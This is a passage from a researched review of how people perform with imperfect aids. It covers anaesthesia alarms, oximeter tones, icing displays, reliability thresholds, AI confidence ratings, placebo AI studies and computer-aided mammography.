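- alarms that the anaesthetist ignored as a nuisance
- alarms that worked as reminders

Corrections and nuisances fit easily into the detection view as hits and false alarms, but intended alarms and reminders do not. An intended alarm gives the anaesthetist no new information, except perhaps confirmation that the equipment has registered what they did. A reminder can be useful even when nothing is wrong with the patient, because its purpose is to make the anaesthetist look.

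Seagull and Sanderson found that the number of alarms depended strongly on the type of surgery and its phase. Some alarms sounded mostly in one phase, and anaesthetists responded differently in different phases. A single hit rate and false-alarm rate for a whole operation would therefore describe an alarm poorly. The anaesthetist knows which phase the operation is in and can interpret each alarm with that in mind.

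Watson and colleagues' observations at the Royal Adelaide Hospital suggest the same thing. The table shows how many times a measurement crossed an alarm limit.

| Phase | Limits crossed | Led to a response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 125 | 20 | 16% |
| Maintenance | 232 | 29 | 12.5% |
| Emergence | 124 | 1 | 0.8% |

Over the whole operation, about one crossing in ten led to a response, compared with 3.4% of all alarm sounds. (The responses in the three phases add up to 50, but the overall total is 46.) The rate for sounds is lower because nearly two-thirds of them only repeated an alarm that had already begun. Even if an anaesthetist dealt with a problem promptly, several sounds would be counted as ignored if the alarm took a while to stop.

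Many of the alarms were nuisances. One anaesthetist explained that the heart-trace alarm went off every time the surgeon used diathermy, an electric current that cuts or seals tissue. Little could be done about it, and silencing it might mean missing an alarm that mattered. During emergence, the monitors gave many warnings of disconnected sensors, just when anaesthetists were busy with a waking patient. Watson and colleagues also counted 10 episodes in which somebody had silenced all the main monitor's alarms for long periods. Silencing led to missed warnings in the operation where the anaesthetist had a finger ready before the alarms sounded. Other devices later reached their limits and flashed, but the anaesthetist was by then busy with the patient and didn't notice.

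Yet the 3.4% figure counts only adjustments intended to change the patient's state. An anaesthetist who heard an alarm, looked at the trend and rightly decided to wait would count as not having responded, as would one who had set the alarm as a reminder. Watson and colleagues recorded anaesthetists changing alarm limits and using alarms as prompts to check trends, which resembles what the nuclear operators did. The newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2019) likewise notes that a mild deviation might call only for an assessment of the patient and heightened alertness. The figure is therefore a minimum for how often alarms were useful. The true rate can't be calculated from it, because alarms that prompted a useful check are counted together with those dismissed as a nuisance.

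Later counts leave the same doubt, though they make it smaller. OpenAnesthesia's *Clinical alarms and alarm fatigue* cites a study of planned heart surgery in which equipment produced 1.2 alarms a minute, 80% of them with no therapeutic consequence. That 80% could also include alarms that informed the anaesthetist without changing treatment. In *Intra-operative monitoring*, De Man, Greuters and Boer (2013) used a broader standard. They recorded an alarm every 2.9 minutes and judged the vast majority clinically irrelevant, which presumably excludes alarms that told the anaesthetist something worth knowing. Most alarms that lead to no action are probably nuisances. Some do remind or confirm, but nobody has shown that these are common enough to justify the noise.

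### Whether an alarm should inform at all

Engineers disagree about whether alarms should have these other uses. Two influential industrial guidelines, EEMUA 191 (1999) and ISA 18.2 (2009), require every alarm to prompt a unique action by the operator, so an alarm that only informs should be removed. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* similarly lists alarms that serve as status messages, along with nuisance alarms, among the typical problems of alarm systems. But IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), guidance for the oil and gas industry, lists helping to determine the plant's status as an objective separate from prompting action.

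There is a good reason for the strict rule. Stanton cites an estimate that a nuclear power station may present 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident. At that rate, every alarm that merely describes the state of the plant makes it harder to find one that needs a response. But *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing*, in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, describes plant staff who refuse to give up alarms that call for no action, and attributes this to obstinacy and exaggerated fears. Mumaw and colleagues' findings suggest a more charitable explanation, that some of those alarms tell staff something they want to know, though an alarm may not be a good way to tell them.

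Seagull, Xiao and colleagues (2000) distinguish alerting from informing in *Auditory Alarms*. Conventional medical alarms alert people to a possible problem without specifying what it is. An informative sound would carry diagnostic information without interrupting other work or requiring anyone to look at a screen. If designers can provide such sounds, they can reserve alarms for events that need action and still support awareness.

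### Directing attention before the alarm

The theoretical argument for informative sounds comes from David Woods, a specialist in how people manage faults in complex systems. According to Watson and colleagues, his 1995 paper treated an alarm system as an attempt to direct the operator's attention. By that standard, a correct alert can still be a bad one if it distracts the operator from something more urgent. The operator also has to give an alert some attention just to find out whether it matters. Woods also noted that alarms often go off together or in cascades, which makes a difficult situation harder.

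He argued that sound should instead keep operators constantly aware in the background, at what he called a "pre-attentive" level. When a measurement begins to change, the sound changes with it, and the operator turns to that measurement before any alarm. The alarm then becomes unnecessary, or the operator already knows what it is about when it sounds.

Sanderson (2006), in *The multimodal world of medical monitoring displays*, illustrates peripheral monitoring with the noise of air flowing through an anaesthesia machine. An anaesthetist busy with another task does not listen to the noise, but will notice it if it grows louder or when the task ends. Sanderson contrasts this with relying on screens or alarms. Someone who relies on a screen has to keep looking back at it and can miss whatever happens between glances, while someone who relies on alarms learns nothing until one interrupts. A continuous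 sound does not have to be looked at, and it does not interrupt anyone while all is well.

The pulse oximeter's beep is the standard example. Suppose a patient's saturation falls steadily from 98% by three percentage points a minute, the pulse is 75 beats a minute and the alarm limit is 90%. If the pitch drops with each percentage point, the first drop comes after 20 seconds. The alarm sounds after 2 minutes and 40 seconds, by which time the anaesthetist has heard about 200 beeps and eight drops in pitch. If saturation falls ten times as fast, the alarm sounds after 16 seconds and the tone gives much less warning, but the speed at which the pitch drops is also informative.

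Raising the alarm limit to 97% would give an equally early warning, but the alarm would also sound for every harmless dip. The tone avoids this by letting the listener decide what counts as abnormal. A listener can worry about a small drop just after inserting a breathing tube and ignore the same drop when somebody has moved the patient's hand. The tone therefore gives graded evidence, but that is not enough by itself, since a graded number beside the aid's answer made no detectable difference to Bartlett and McCarley's participants. The tone may be easier to use than that number because it follows one patient over time and nobody has to read it.

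Watson and colleagues report that anaesthetists often look at the oximeter's screen when the pitch or rhythm of its tone changes, before saturation reaches the alarm limit. Experiments support part of this account. Sanderson describes an experiment by Craven and McIndoe (1999) in which people noticed falling saturation significantly faster with a varying tone than with a fixed one. She also cites Morris and Mohacsi (2005), who found that anaesthetists judging saturation from the tone consistently overestimated it and underestimated how far it had changed. The tone is evidently better at prompting anaesthetists to check the screen than at replacing that check, and an anaesthetist who relied on it alone might become concerned too late.

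For evidence from practice, Watson and colleagues cite the Australian Incident Monitoring Study, which collected reports of incidents in anaesthesia. The pulse oximeter was the first to detect 27% of the roughly 1,250 incidents that a monitor could pick up, more than any other device. The capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, was next with 24%. These figures are for the device as a whole, so they don't separate the effect of the tone from that of the alarm or the number on the screen. Incident reports also can't show whether patients fare better because of the device, which took a randomized trial to test.

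The oximeter's alarm has a much poorer record than those figures might suggest. *Pulse Oximeter Alarms* summarises a study of a children's intensive care unit in Boston, where an observer recorded alarms during 298 hours of monitoring. The saturation alarm accounted for 43% of all alarms, but it indicated a real and clinically relevant fall only 5% of the times it sounded. The tone and the alarm use the same sensor, so they share any measurement errors. Evaluating the sensor, or the alarm alone, would show little about how useful the tone is.

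The alarm is still needed. Removing the limit alarms for oxygen and breathing, as in Watson and colleagues' calculation, would also have removed 10 alarms that they had classed as useful, including seven that anaesthetists had responded to. A continuous sound would still have carried the information, but nobody knows whether the anaesthetists would have noticed it. Watson and colleagues suggested that the alarms might be reserved for more extreme values, and did not recommend removing them. According to Sanderson, a workshop that the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation held in 2004 similarly proposed that both the varying tone and the low-saturation alarm should be audible.

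Researchers have tried to repeat the oximeter's success with other measurements. Sanderson describes an experiment in which she and Watson gave anaesthetists the oximeter tone together with a new sound that conveyed the rate and depth of breathing and the carbon dioxide in each breath. The anaesthetists judged the patient's state as accurately by ear as from a screen, and did better at another task they were doing at the same time. In an experiment by Seagull and colleagues, people detected changes faster with a screen than with sound, but again did better at the other task with sound. Measuring only detection would have shown no advantage for sound in the first experiment and a disadvantage in the second, because the benefit was in the other task.

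However, displays designed to support awareness do not always do so. Sanderson reviews one by Zhang and colleagues that combined eight vital signs into a three-dimensional picture. Anaesthetists using it were faster in two of four test scenarios and had better situational awareness in only one, which she calls "not a strong result".

### Showing the situation or recommending a response

The distinction between informing and alerting resembles the one between status and command displays. A status display shows what is happening and leaves the response to the operator, while a command display recommends a response without giving the reasons. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, applies this distinction to a tool that helps naval officers decide whether an approaching aircraft is a threat. It cites research by Andre and Wickens in which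 status displays helped people understand the state of a system more accurately. To check a command display's recommendation, a user has to work backwards from the response to the situation that would justify it.

The naval tool shows that one display can do both. In earlier experiments, most of the officers' recorded errors were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure in time. One part of the tool therefore lists the planned actions as bars along a distance scale, each covering the range at which that action would work. A moving pointer marks the aircraft's current distance, so officers can see why each recommended action is due. Hutchins and colleagues report that experienced officers made significantly better decisions with the tool, but it had six parts, and that result doesn't show how much this one contributed.

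*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) directly compares the two kinds of display, using ice on aircraft, which is hard for pilots to diagnose. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of the 386 pilots who replied relied mainly on looking for ice. But pilots cannot always see the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the tail, where ice calls for a different response from ice on the main wing.

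Sarter and Schroeder assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed the location of the ice, and one had a command display that showed the recommended response. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking ice can cause in an aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The aids were right 70% of the time.

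Both aids helped pilots when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, report that pilots stalled, meaning the aircraft lost lift, in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with an accurate aid and 89% with an inaccurate one. The aid was right 70% of the time, which gives an overall stall rate of about 39%, so on this measure pilots would have done better without it. If the 18% and 89% rates stayed the same, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to bring the overall rate down to 30%.

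Those stall figures do not separate the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm with the command display, and also when the icing was of an unfamiliar kind. They concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues add, however, that when a pilot has to act immediately, as in a stall, a recommended response may be worth the risk that it is sometimes wrong. A status display suits cases where there is more time, or where a wrong action would be very serious.

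The difference between the displays is hard to explain on a simple version of the detection view. If each location of ice has one correct response, then a display that reports ice on the tailplane and a display that commands the response to it give the same information, and an operator who made the best use of both would fly equally well with either. On the awareness view, a pilot who knows only the supposed location has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that the aircraft is not behaving as it should with ice there. A pilot who is given a command does not have to work out the response. But a detection theorist can also explain the result, by saying that pilots give too much weight to an aid that phrases its output as an instruction. Sarter and Schroeder's results concern how well pilots handled the aircraft, and they fit either explanation. To choose between them, an experimenter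 would also have to measure what the pilots understood about the ice when the display was wrong.

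## Can an aid with little or no detection value help?

The icing displays gave pilots information about where the ice was, so any benefit might have come from that information. A cleaner test uses an uninformative aid, whose output is unrelated to whether a signal is present. If operators perform better with this aid than without it, the improvement cannot come from information about the signal.

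An aid might help in at least four other ways:

- It might save effort, leaving the operator more attention for another task.
- It might renew attention by prompting an operator whose mind has drifted to look again.
- It might raise the operator's expectations. Someone who believes that help is at hand may work with more confidence or more care.
- It might improve situational awareness.

A prompt to look again may improve performance and also leave the operator better informed, but better performance alone doesn't show that awareness improved.

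### The 70% crossover

Most research on poor aids concerns aids that still have some detection value. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled 35 data points from 20 studies that compared performance with and without an imperfect aid. The benefit rose with the aid's reliability, the share of its outputs that were correct. Below about 70% reliability, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it.

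In *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) list the conditions a study had to meet, though they count 16 qualifying studies, not 20. Users had to be able to see all the raw data the aid used. They also had to have experienced the aid's errors in training, or at least know that it made them. The harm below 70% therefore can't be explained by users believing a bad aid was perfect or having no other information.

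If half of the cases contain a signal and the aid is not biased toward yes or no, a reliability of 70% corresponds to a d' of about 1.05. By Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, such an aid should add about five percentage points to the accuracy of an operator with a d' of 1, and an ideal operator would lose no accuracy even with an aid that is 50% reliable. The crossover near 70% therefore reflects how people use aids as well as how much information the aids provide.

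The figure is also very uncertain. Rein and colleagues ran a more formal meta-analysis of 12 studies and put the crossover at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. The interval extends below 50%, and if the true crossover were that low, an aid with no information would help on average in a balanced task. The data don't show this, but they are too noisy to rule it out. Hit rates, false-alarm rates and the share of alerts that were correct had no statistically reliable relationship with the benefit.

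Rein and colleagues wanted a standard for Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close. They found that its reliability depended on which pairs of aircraft they counted. Most pairs never come near each other, and the program correctly gives no warning about them. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval when they counted a large set of these cases as correct answers, and below it when they counted none. A rule such as "install the aid if it is more than 70% reliable" is therefore of little use until someone decides which cases to count.

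Other work does not suggest a sharp threshold either. Bartlett's 60% aid did not improve performance, but participants used it almost optimally. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* puts the threshold at around 75%. Both pooled analyses compared performance, not awareness, and combined any benefits of the aids into one number. They can suggest how poor an aid may be before it becomes a liability, but not why a poor aid sometimes helps.

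### A less accurate aid can carry more information

Reliability also doesn't capture all the information an aid may give its user. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied AI systems that give a confidence rating with each answer. Systems differ in metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well these ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measure it as the probability that the AI gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one.

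Their model assumes a user who accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is more likely to be right than the user is. In the simplest version, the user is equally sure of every answer. If the user is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, the probability that the final answer is right is

$$P = h\,[\,a\,\Phi(r) + (1-a)\,\Phi(r+m)\,] + a\,[\,1-\Phi(r)\,]$$

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(h)-\operatorname{logit}(a)}{m} - \frac{m}{2}$$

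Here *m* is the gap between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a logit scale. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point, and logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). The first part of the formula covers cases where users keep their own answer because the AI is not confident enough. The second covers cases where the AI is confident enough for users to accept its answer and that answer is right.

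Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 people, who watched moving dots for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Each person completed 100 trials with one of five simulated AIs and learned the correct answer after every trial. The table's predictions come from putting each group's unaided accuracy into the formula.

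| AI's accuracy | AI's metacognitive sensitivity | Participants alone | Predicted with AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Participants whose AI was right 55% of the time ended up more accurate than three of the four groups whose AI was right 66% of the time. They could accept the AI's answer when its confidence rating was high and keep their own when it was low. Participants whose AI gave useless confidence ratings could not tell when to accept its answer, and they did about as well as they would have by copying it every time.

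This benefit still comes from information, because the confidence rating is evidence about whether the AI's answer is correct. The formula accounts for the benefit without assuming any change in the user's effort, attention or awareness, none of which the experiment measured. A wrong answer marked as doubtful does little damage, but a score based only on the AI's answers counts it the same as a wrong answer given with full confidence. The 55% AI was also far from worthless, since guessing among four colours would be right 25% of the time.

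People used these ratings better than Bartlett and McCarley's participants used the number beside their aid's answer, possibly because a metacognitive sensitivity of 0.99 comes close to labelling each answer right or wrong. Designers may rarely have to choose so starkly between accuracy and useful confidence. When Li and Steyvers tested 102 variants of older open-source language models on reading, the more accurate models also tended to have confidence that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.84. The model of AI-assisted decisions also predicts that a very inaccurate user will do better with the more accurate AI, regardless of its confidence, because that user should always defer to it.

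### How a weak aid can free attention

Meyer and Kuchar suggested that a fairly poor detector might be worth having if it saved effort. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 cases to check at 30 seconds each, and 10 of them contain a signal. An aid with a d' of 1, set to alert on very weak evidence, might have a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 69%. A reviewer who checked only the roughly 694 cases with alerts would save about two and a half hours and, on average, skip 0.7 of the 10 signals.

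An uninformative aid that stayed silent equally often would save the same amount of time, but the reviewer would skip about three signals, no better than skipping cases at random. The benefit of saving effort therefore depends partly on detection, because even a little information lets the reviewer skip cases while missing far fewer signals. That benefit comes from what the reviewer does with the extra time, so a test that scored only the signals found would show a small loss.

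Wickens and Colcombe examined this trade-off between two tasks. In their first experiment, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, a stand-in for controlling an aircraft. They also watched a traffic display in the corner of the screen for aircraft that would come within three nautical miles. An alert warned of these conflicts. In the second experiment, the alert had a lower threshold, so it missed fewer conflicts and gave more false alarms. The counts below are for the two-valued alerts, which were right for 60 of 80 aircraft at both settings.

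| | Neutral threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that produced an alert | 36 of 46 | 42 of 46 |
| Harmless aircraft that produced an alert | 10 of 34 | 16 of 34 |
| Silences that hid a conflict | 10 of 34 | 4 of 22 |

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is treating silence as a sign that all is well. With the lower threshold, pilots had less reason to comply because more of the alerts were false. They had more reason to rely on silence, and could wait for an alert before checking the traffic display. Wickens and Colcombe report that pilots complied less with the lower threshold but controlled the cursor better and judged conflicts more accurately.

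This supports the saved-effort explanation, with some reservations. The two thresholds were tested in separate experiments, and the alert with the lower threshold was also slightly more sensitive, with a d' of about 1.4 rather than 1.3. Earlier threshold experiments gave ambiguous results for the other task, which Wickens and Colcombe attribute to the extra interruptions from more frequent alerts. In the first experiment, they measured response times, accuracy, tracking error and where the pilots looked. None of these shows how well a pilot understood the surrounding traffic. A pilot who looks at the traffic display only after an alert might know less about it.

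Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, also gave participants a tracking task while they searched images for threats with an imperfect aid. They accepted lower accuracy in finding threats so that they could give more attention to tracking. Someone who judged the aid only by the threats found would mistake this deliberate trade for a failure. The same trade may explain some of the harm below the 70% crossover, if studies scored only the aided task and the benefit was in another task.

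The saving becomes harmful when operators rely on an aid more than its accuracy justifies, because they check it too little and miss its errors. Checking the raw data takes attention, so busy operators have the strongest reason to depend on the aid and the least chance to discover its mistakes. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on a poor aid even when ignoring it would be better. People do adjust to some extent: in a meta-analysis, Schuler found that when a smaller share of alarms was correct, operators less often followed them without checking, and that operators checked other information more often when the aid performed worse. But each check uses some of the attention the aid was supposed to save, so an aid that needs constant checking saves none.

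### Alerts with no content

Saved effort cannot explain a benefit from an aid that gives its user nothing to rely on, such as a content-free alert, which recommends nothing and carries no information about the case. *Rehabilitation of Executive Function* (Manly and colleagues, 2002) tested such alerts on ten patients with brain injuries who had difficulty organising their own behaviour. The patients had 15 minutes to work on several tasks involved in running a hotel, which wasn't enough to finish them all. To do well, they had to keep track of the time and move on before spending too long on one task.

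In one condition, the patients heard tones from time to time. The tones did not indicate which task to do next or when to switch. Even so, the patients managed the tasks better with the tones than without them, and no longer performed significantly worse than a healthy comparison group.

The most natural explanation is that the interruption renewed patients' attention to their goal. Someone absorbed in one task can know that they were told to try every task and still fail to switch, and an interruption gives them a chance to remember what they meant to do. Awareness may also have improved, because a patient who pauses may notice how much time has passed. But Manly and colleagues scored what patients did, not what they knew about the time or the unfinished tasks, so the experiment can't separate renewed attention from improved awareness.

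This result could still fit the detection view, because restored attention should also improve detection. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations leave out that effect, since they hold the operator's own sensitivity fixed and include only the evidence that an aid adds. A content-free alert adds no evidence, so any improvement has to come from a change in the operator.

The experiment doesn't show that an anaesthetist or a control-room operator would benefit. The tones could relieve a specific difficulty that the patients had, but they might only interrupt a healthy person who already has the goal in mind. Long, monotonous watches are a more promising use, since the vigilance decrement affects healthy people too. Even there, people could learn to ignore frequent, meaningless tones, or could respond to them needlessly, as Meyer's students did to worthless warnings.

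### Aids that only seem to exist

A sham aid gives people no information, but they believe they have help. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some participants that a system would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. The puzzles actually came in random order. The first experiment, with 255 people in the analysis, compared three groups. One group expected no adjustment, another expected the difficulty to follow their errors, and the third believed that an AI was using their webcam to read their heart rate and emotions.

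The groups solved 71%, 71% and 68% of the puzzles respectively, and neither sham group differed significantly from the group that expected no help. Workload ratings were also similar. The description measurably raised expectations only in the group that expected the difficulty to follow their errors, so the comparison was a weak test of the webcam story.

The second experiment had a stronger design, in which all 75 people analysed solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, in one order or the other. Before starting, they expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. They solved about 24 in both conditions (61.2% with the AI and 60.8% without it). In a Bayesian comparison, the data were 7.7 times more likely if there was no difference than under the alternative hypothesis. Participants still believed afterwards that they had done better with the AI.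 There was no sign that the sham saved effort, as they rated the workload slightly higher with it, though the difference was not statistically significant.

People who expected a larger gain from the AI tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.28. Kosch and colleagues treat this as partial support for an effect on performance. But a correlation can't show that expecting help caused people to solve more puzzles, and raising the group's expectations did not raise its score.

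Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, did find a gain. Their participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and chose which of two similar letters it had been, such as E or F. They were told that an AI set the pace according to their stress, measured by electrodes on the hand, but the AI was a sham. Each person did 200 trials with it "active" and 200 with it "inactive". About half had read that the system improved performance, and the others that it worsened performance and raised stress.

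The analysis of performance covered 58 people. Accuracy was 90.1% with the sham active and 89.4% with it inactive, a difference of about one and a half letters in 200. Responses were 7 milliseconds faster with the sham active (604 versus 611), a small standardised effect of 0.12. Practice made responses 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first, about three times the difference between conditions. Kloft and colleagues balanced the order of the conditions, so practice should not have favoured the sham.

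Because people can trade speed for accuracy, Kloft and colleagues analysed both together with a drift-diffusion model. It represents a decision as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. Three quantities determine how long this takes and how often the answer is right:

- The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence accumulates. Like d', it is higher for someone who can tell the letters apart more easily.
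- The boundary separation is the amount of evidence the person requires before answering.
- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as registering the letter and pressing the key.

The estimates imply that with the sham active, the drift rate was about 6% higher, the boundaries about 2% further apart and the non-decision time about 4% shorter. On this analysis, participants took in evidence faster and required slightly more of it, which is how they could be both quicker and more accurate. If that is right, the sham slightly improved participants' own sensitivity even though its d' was zero.

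The gain is far from certain. The evidence for better accuracy only just met the threshold that Kloft and colleagues had set. They had expected people with a positive description to require less evidence, and found the opposite. They also departed from their registered plan by analysing the two groups together and by excluding only responses faster than 150 milliseconds, instead of 300. They give reasons for both changes, but a small effect can depend on such choices. Their online follow-up with 90 people confirmed that many expect an AI to help even after reading that it makes performance worse, but it did not test the gain in performance because participants did not do the letter task.

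The two sets of experiments may not conflict. Kosch and colleagues planned their second experiment to detect a difference of 2.8 percentage points, about four times the gain in accuracy that Kloft and colleagues found. They could easily have missed a gain that small on the word puzzles, if there was one.

It is also unclear whether expectation caused the gain. The negative description did not remove it, which makes sense if people expected help regardless of what they read. But the gain also did not depend on whether participants said they had believed in the AI. Only 27 of the 64 who answered said they had fully believed in it, though they were asked after learning of the deception, which may have affected their answers. In the active condition, participants also read that the system was monitoring their behaviour and stress. People who think they are being watched may concentrate harder,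 and that would be renewed attention. Workload ratings and skin conductance did not differ between the conditions. Kloft and colleagues did not measure situational awareness, and identifying single letters gave participants little to keep track of.

Expecting an aid to help can also make decisions worse. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Villa and colleagues in which people with high expectations of a sham system took greater risks than they did without it. If an operator did the same with a real but weak aid, the harm from the extra risk could outweigh the benefit of the aid's information.

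## Can an accurate aid make people detect less?

A person can miss more with an aid than without one, even if the aid is usually right. Suppose a program marks suspicious areas on a scan but leaves one tumour unmarked. One radiologist notices the tumour but decides it is harmless because the program did not mark it. Another looks only briefly at the unmarked areas and never sees the tumour. Both fail to diagnose it because of the program, but only the second saw less than she would have without it.

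The radiologist who dismissed the tumour had her usual evidence but gave too much weight to the program's failure to flag it. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations cover that mistake but not skipped areas, because they treat the operator's own d' as fixed, and someone who looks at less of the scan has a lower d'. Radiologists can correct their weighting if they know how often the program misses tumours, but someone has to look at a skipped area to find a tumour there.

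An operator's hit rate can be lower when the aid gives no alert, even if neither mistake has occurred. In Meyer and Kuchar's worked example, the unaided operator finds 88% of signals. With the aid, an ideal operator finds 97% of the signals that set off an alert and 57% of those that do not. The total number of misses hardly changes, and false alarms fall. An evaluator who looked only at signals without an alert would see the hit rate drop from 88% to 57%, even though the operator had used the aid perfectly. To establish harm, the evaluator has to count the gains as well, or show that the operator looked at less.

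An aid may also do harm without misleading anyone. Checking false prompts takes time and attention. An organisation that installs an aid may also change who does the work, for example by replacing two readers with one.

### Missed targets beside cued ones

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) tested whether pointing to one target makes people miss another. Sixteen participants, half of them military personnel, searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display, which overlays symbols on the wearer's view. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but none of the soldiers. The arrows were always right, and a frame replaced the arrow when its target came into view.

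One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. No arrow ever pointed to the device. Participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else, and the experimenters gave it a higher contrast than the other targets so that it would stand out.

Participants found nearly all of the tanks and soldiers. They found the device 72% of the time when it was near a soldier but only 53% of the time when it was near a tank. Mines give the clearest measure of the arrow's benefit because they appeared both with and without one. People found mines much faster with the arrow, and no less accurately. The arrows therefore saved time on ordinary targets, but they also appear to have made people miss 19 more of every 100 devices, which were the most important targets.

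The design leaves some doubt about the cause. Each trial ended when the participant had reported one object, so the arrow may have led people to the tank before they came across the device. Tanks and soldiers also look different, and the device never appeared with a mine, a pairing that would have isolated the arrow's effect.

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, review Yeh's research on cueing and offer another explanation, which they call overlay clutter: symbols in front of the scene make small targets behind them harder to see. Clutter alone should have the same effect however often the cues are right. But Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people detected more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. This suggests that people search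 less of the scene when they can depend on a cue, although clutter may also contribute.

Making a cue less reliable is not a good solution, however. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets with cues that were right either 100% or 75% of the time. Warden and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that imperfect cues help less than perfect ones. Users may take longer to check imperfect cues, or may follow them to the wrong place.

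Warden and colleagues also measured how much a reliable cue can help. Twenty-four people wearing an augmented-reality headset had to find one of 32 toy-block models spread in a half-circle around them. They took 10.2 seconds on average with no cue, 9.2 with a picture of the target, 6.7 with a small map of its location and 4.9 with an arrow pointing to it. The arrow saves time because the wearer doesn't have to look at the other objects, but for the same reason the wearer might miss an unexpected one. This experiment could measure only the benefit, because there was never another target to miss.

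### Cancers that the software did not mark

The best evidence about experts comes from breast screening. A reader, usually a radiologist, examines mammograms (X-rays) of both breasts and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the late 1990s, manufacturers introduced computer-aided detection (CAD), software that puts marks called prompts on areas that might be cancer. One early system, R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers in the manufacturer's evaluation but averaged two prompts per case, so most of them were false.

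In a British trial by Taylor and colleagues (2004), 50 readers each judged 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, once with prompts and once without. On average, the prompts had no significant effect on how many cancers the readers recalled or how many healthy women they correctly cleared.

The software missed too few cancers in that trial to show how readers respond when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore gave 20 of the same readers 60 new cases (*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, 2004). Thirty contained cancer, including 20 chosen because the software had failed to mark the tumour. In nine of these 20 it had placed no prompts, and in the other 11 it had marked only the wrong areas. Readers recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the software, to find out whether the cases were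 just hard.

| Cases | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers with a correct prompt | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with prompts only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no prompts | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with prompts | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases with no prompts | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard, and readers without the software missed about a third of the cancers. Readers with the software missed nearly half, and the difference was largest for cancers without prompts. Distraction from checking false prompts is a poor explanation, because it should have caused the greatest loss where prompts were in the wrong place, not where there were none.

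The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, which seriously weakens the comparison. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. Readers with the software also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, where no missing prompt could mislead them. That difference was not statistically significant, but it could mean that this group was less willing to recall anyone.

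Wrong weighting and narrowed search both predict more misses where there are no prompts. The false-alarm rate helps to separate them, because readers who merely required more evidence should also have recalled fewer healthy women, and they did. However, for the cases without prompts, the figures in the table correspond to a d' of about 1.07 without the software and 0.75 with it, so a stricter criterion doesn't explain the whole loss. Examining those cases less thoroughly would produce such a drop in d'.

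However, some of these cancers may have been invisible. Six experienced readers looked at them again, knowing where the tumours were. From their comments, Alberdi and colleagues judged that six of the cancers, including four without prompts, probably could not be detected on a mammogram. Leaving out those four, readers recalled 54% of the cancers without prompts when they worked without the software and 33% when they worked with it. If the false-alarm rates stay the same, d' is about 1.27 without the software and 1.11 with it. A stricter criterion alone would have lowered the hit rate from 54% to about 39%, which accounts for 15 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups. These estimates are rough because they pool many readers and cases, but they leave a much smaller difference for narrowed search to explain.

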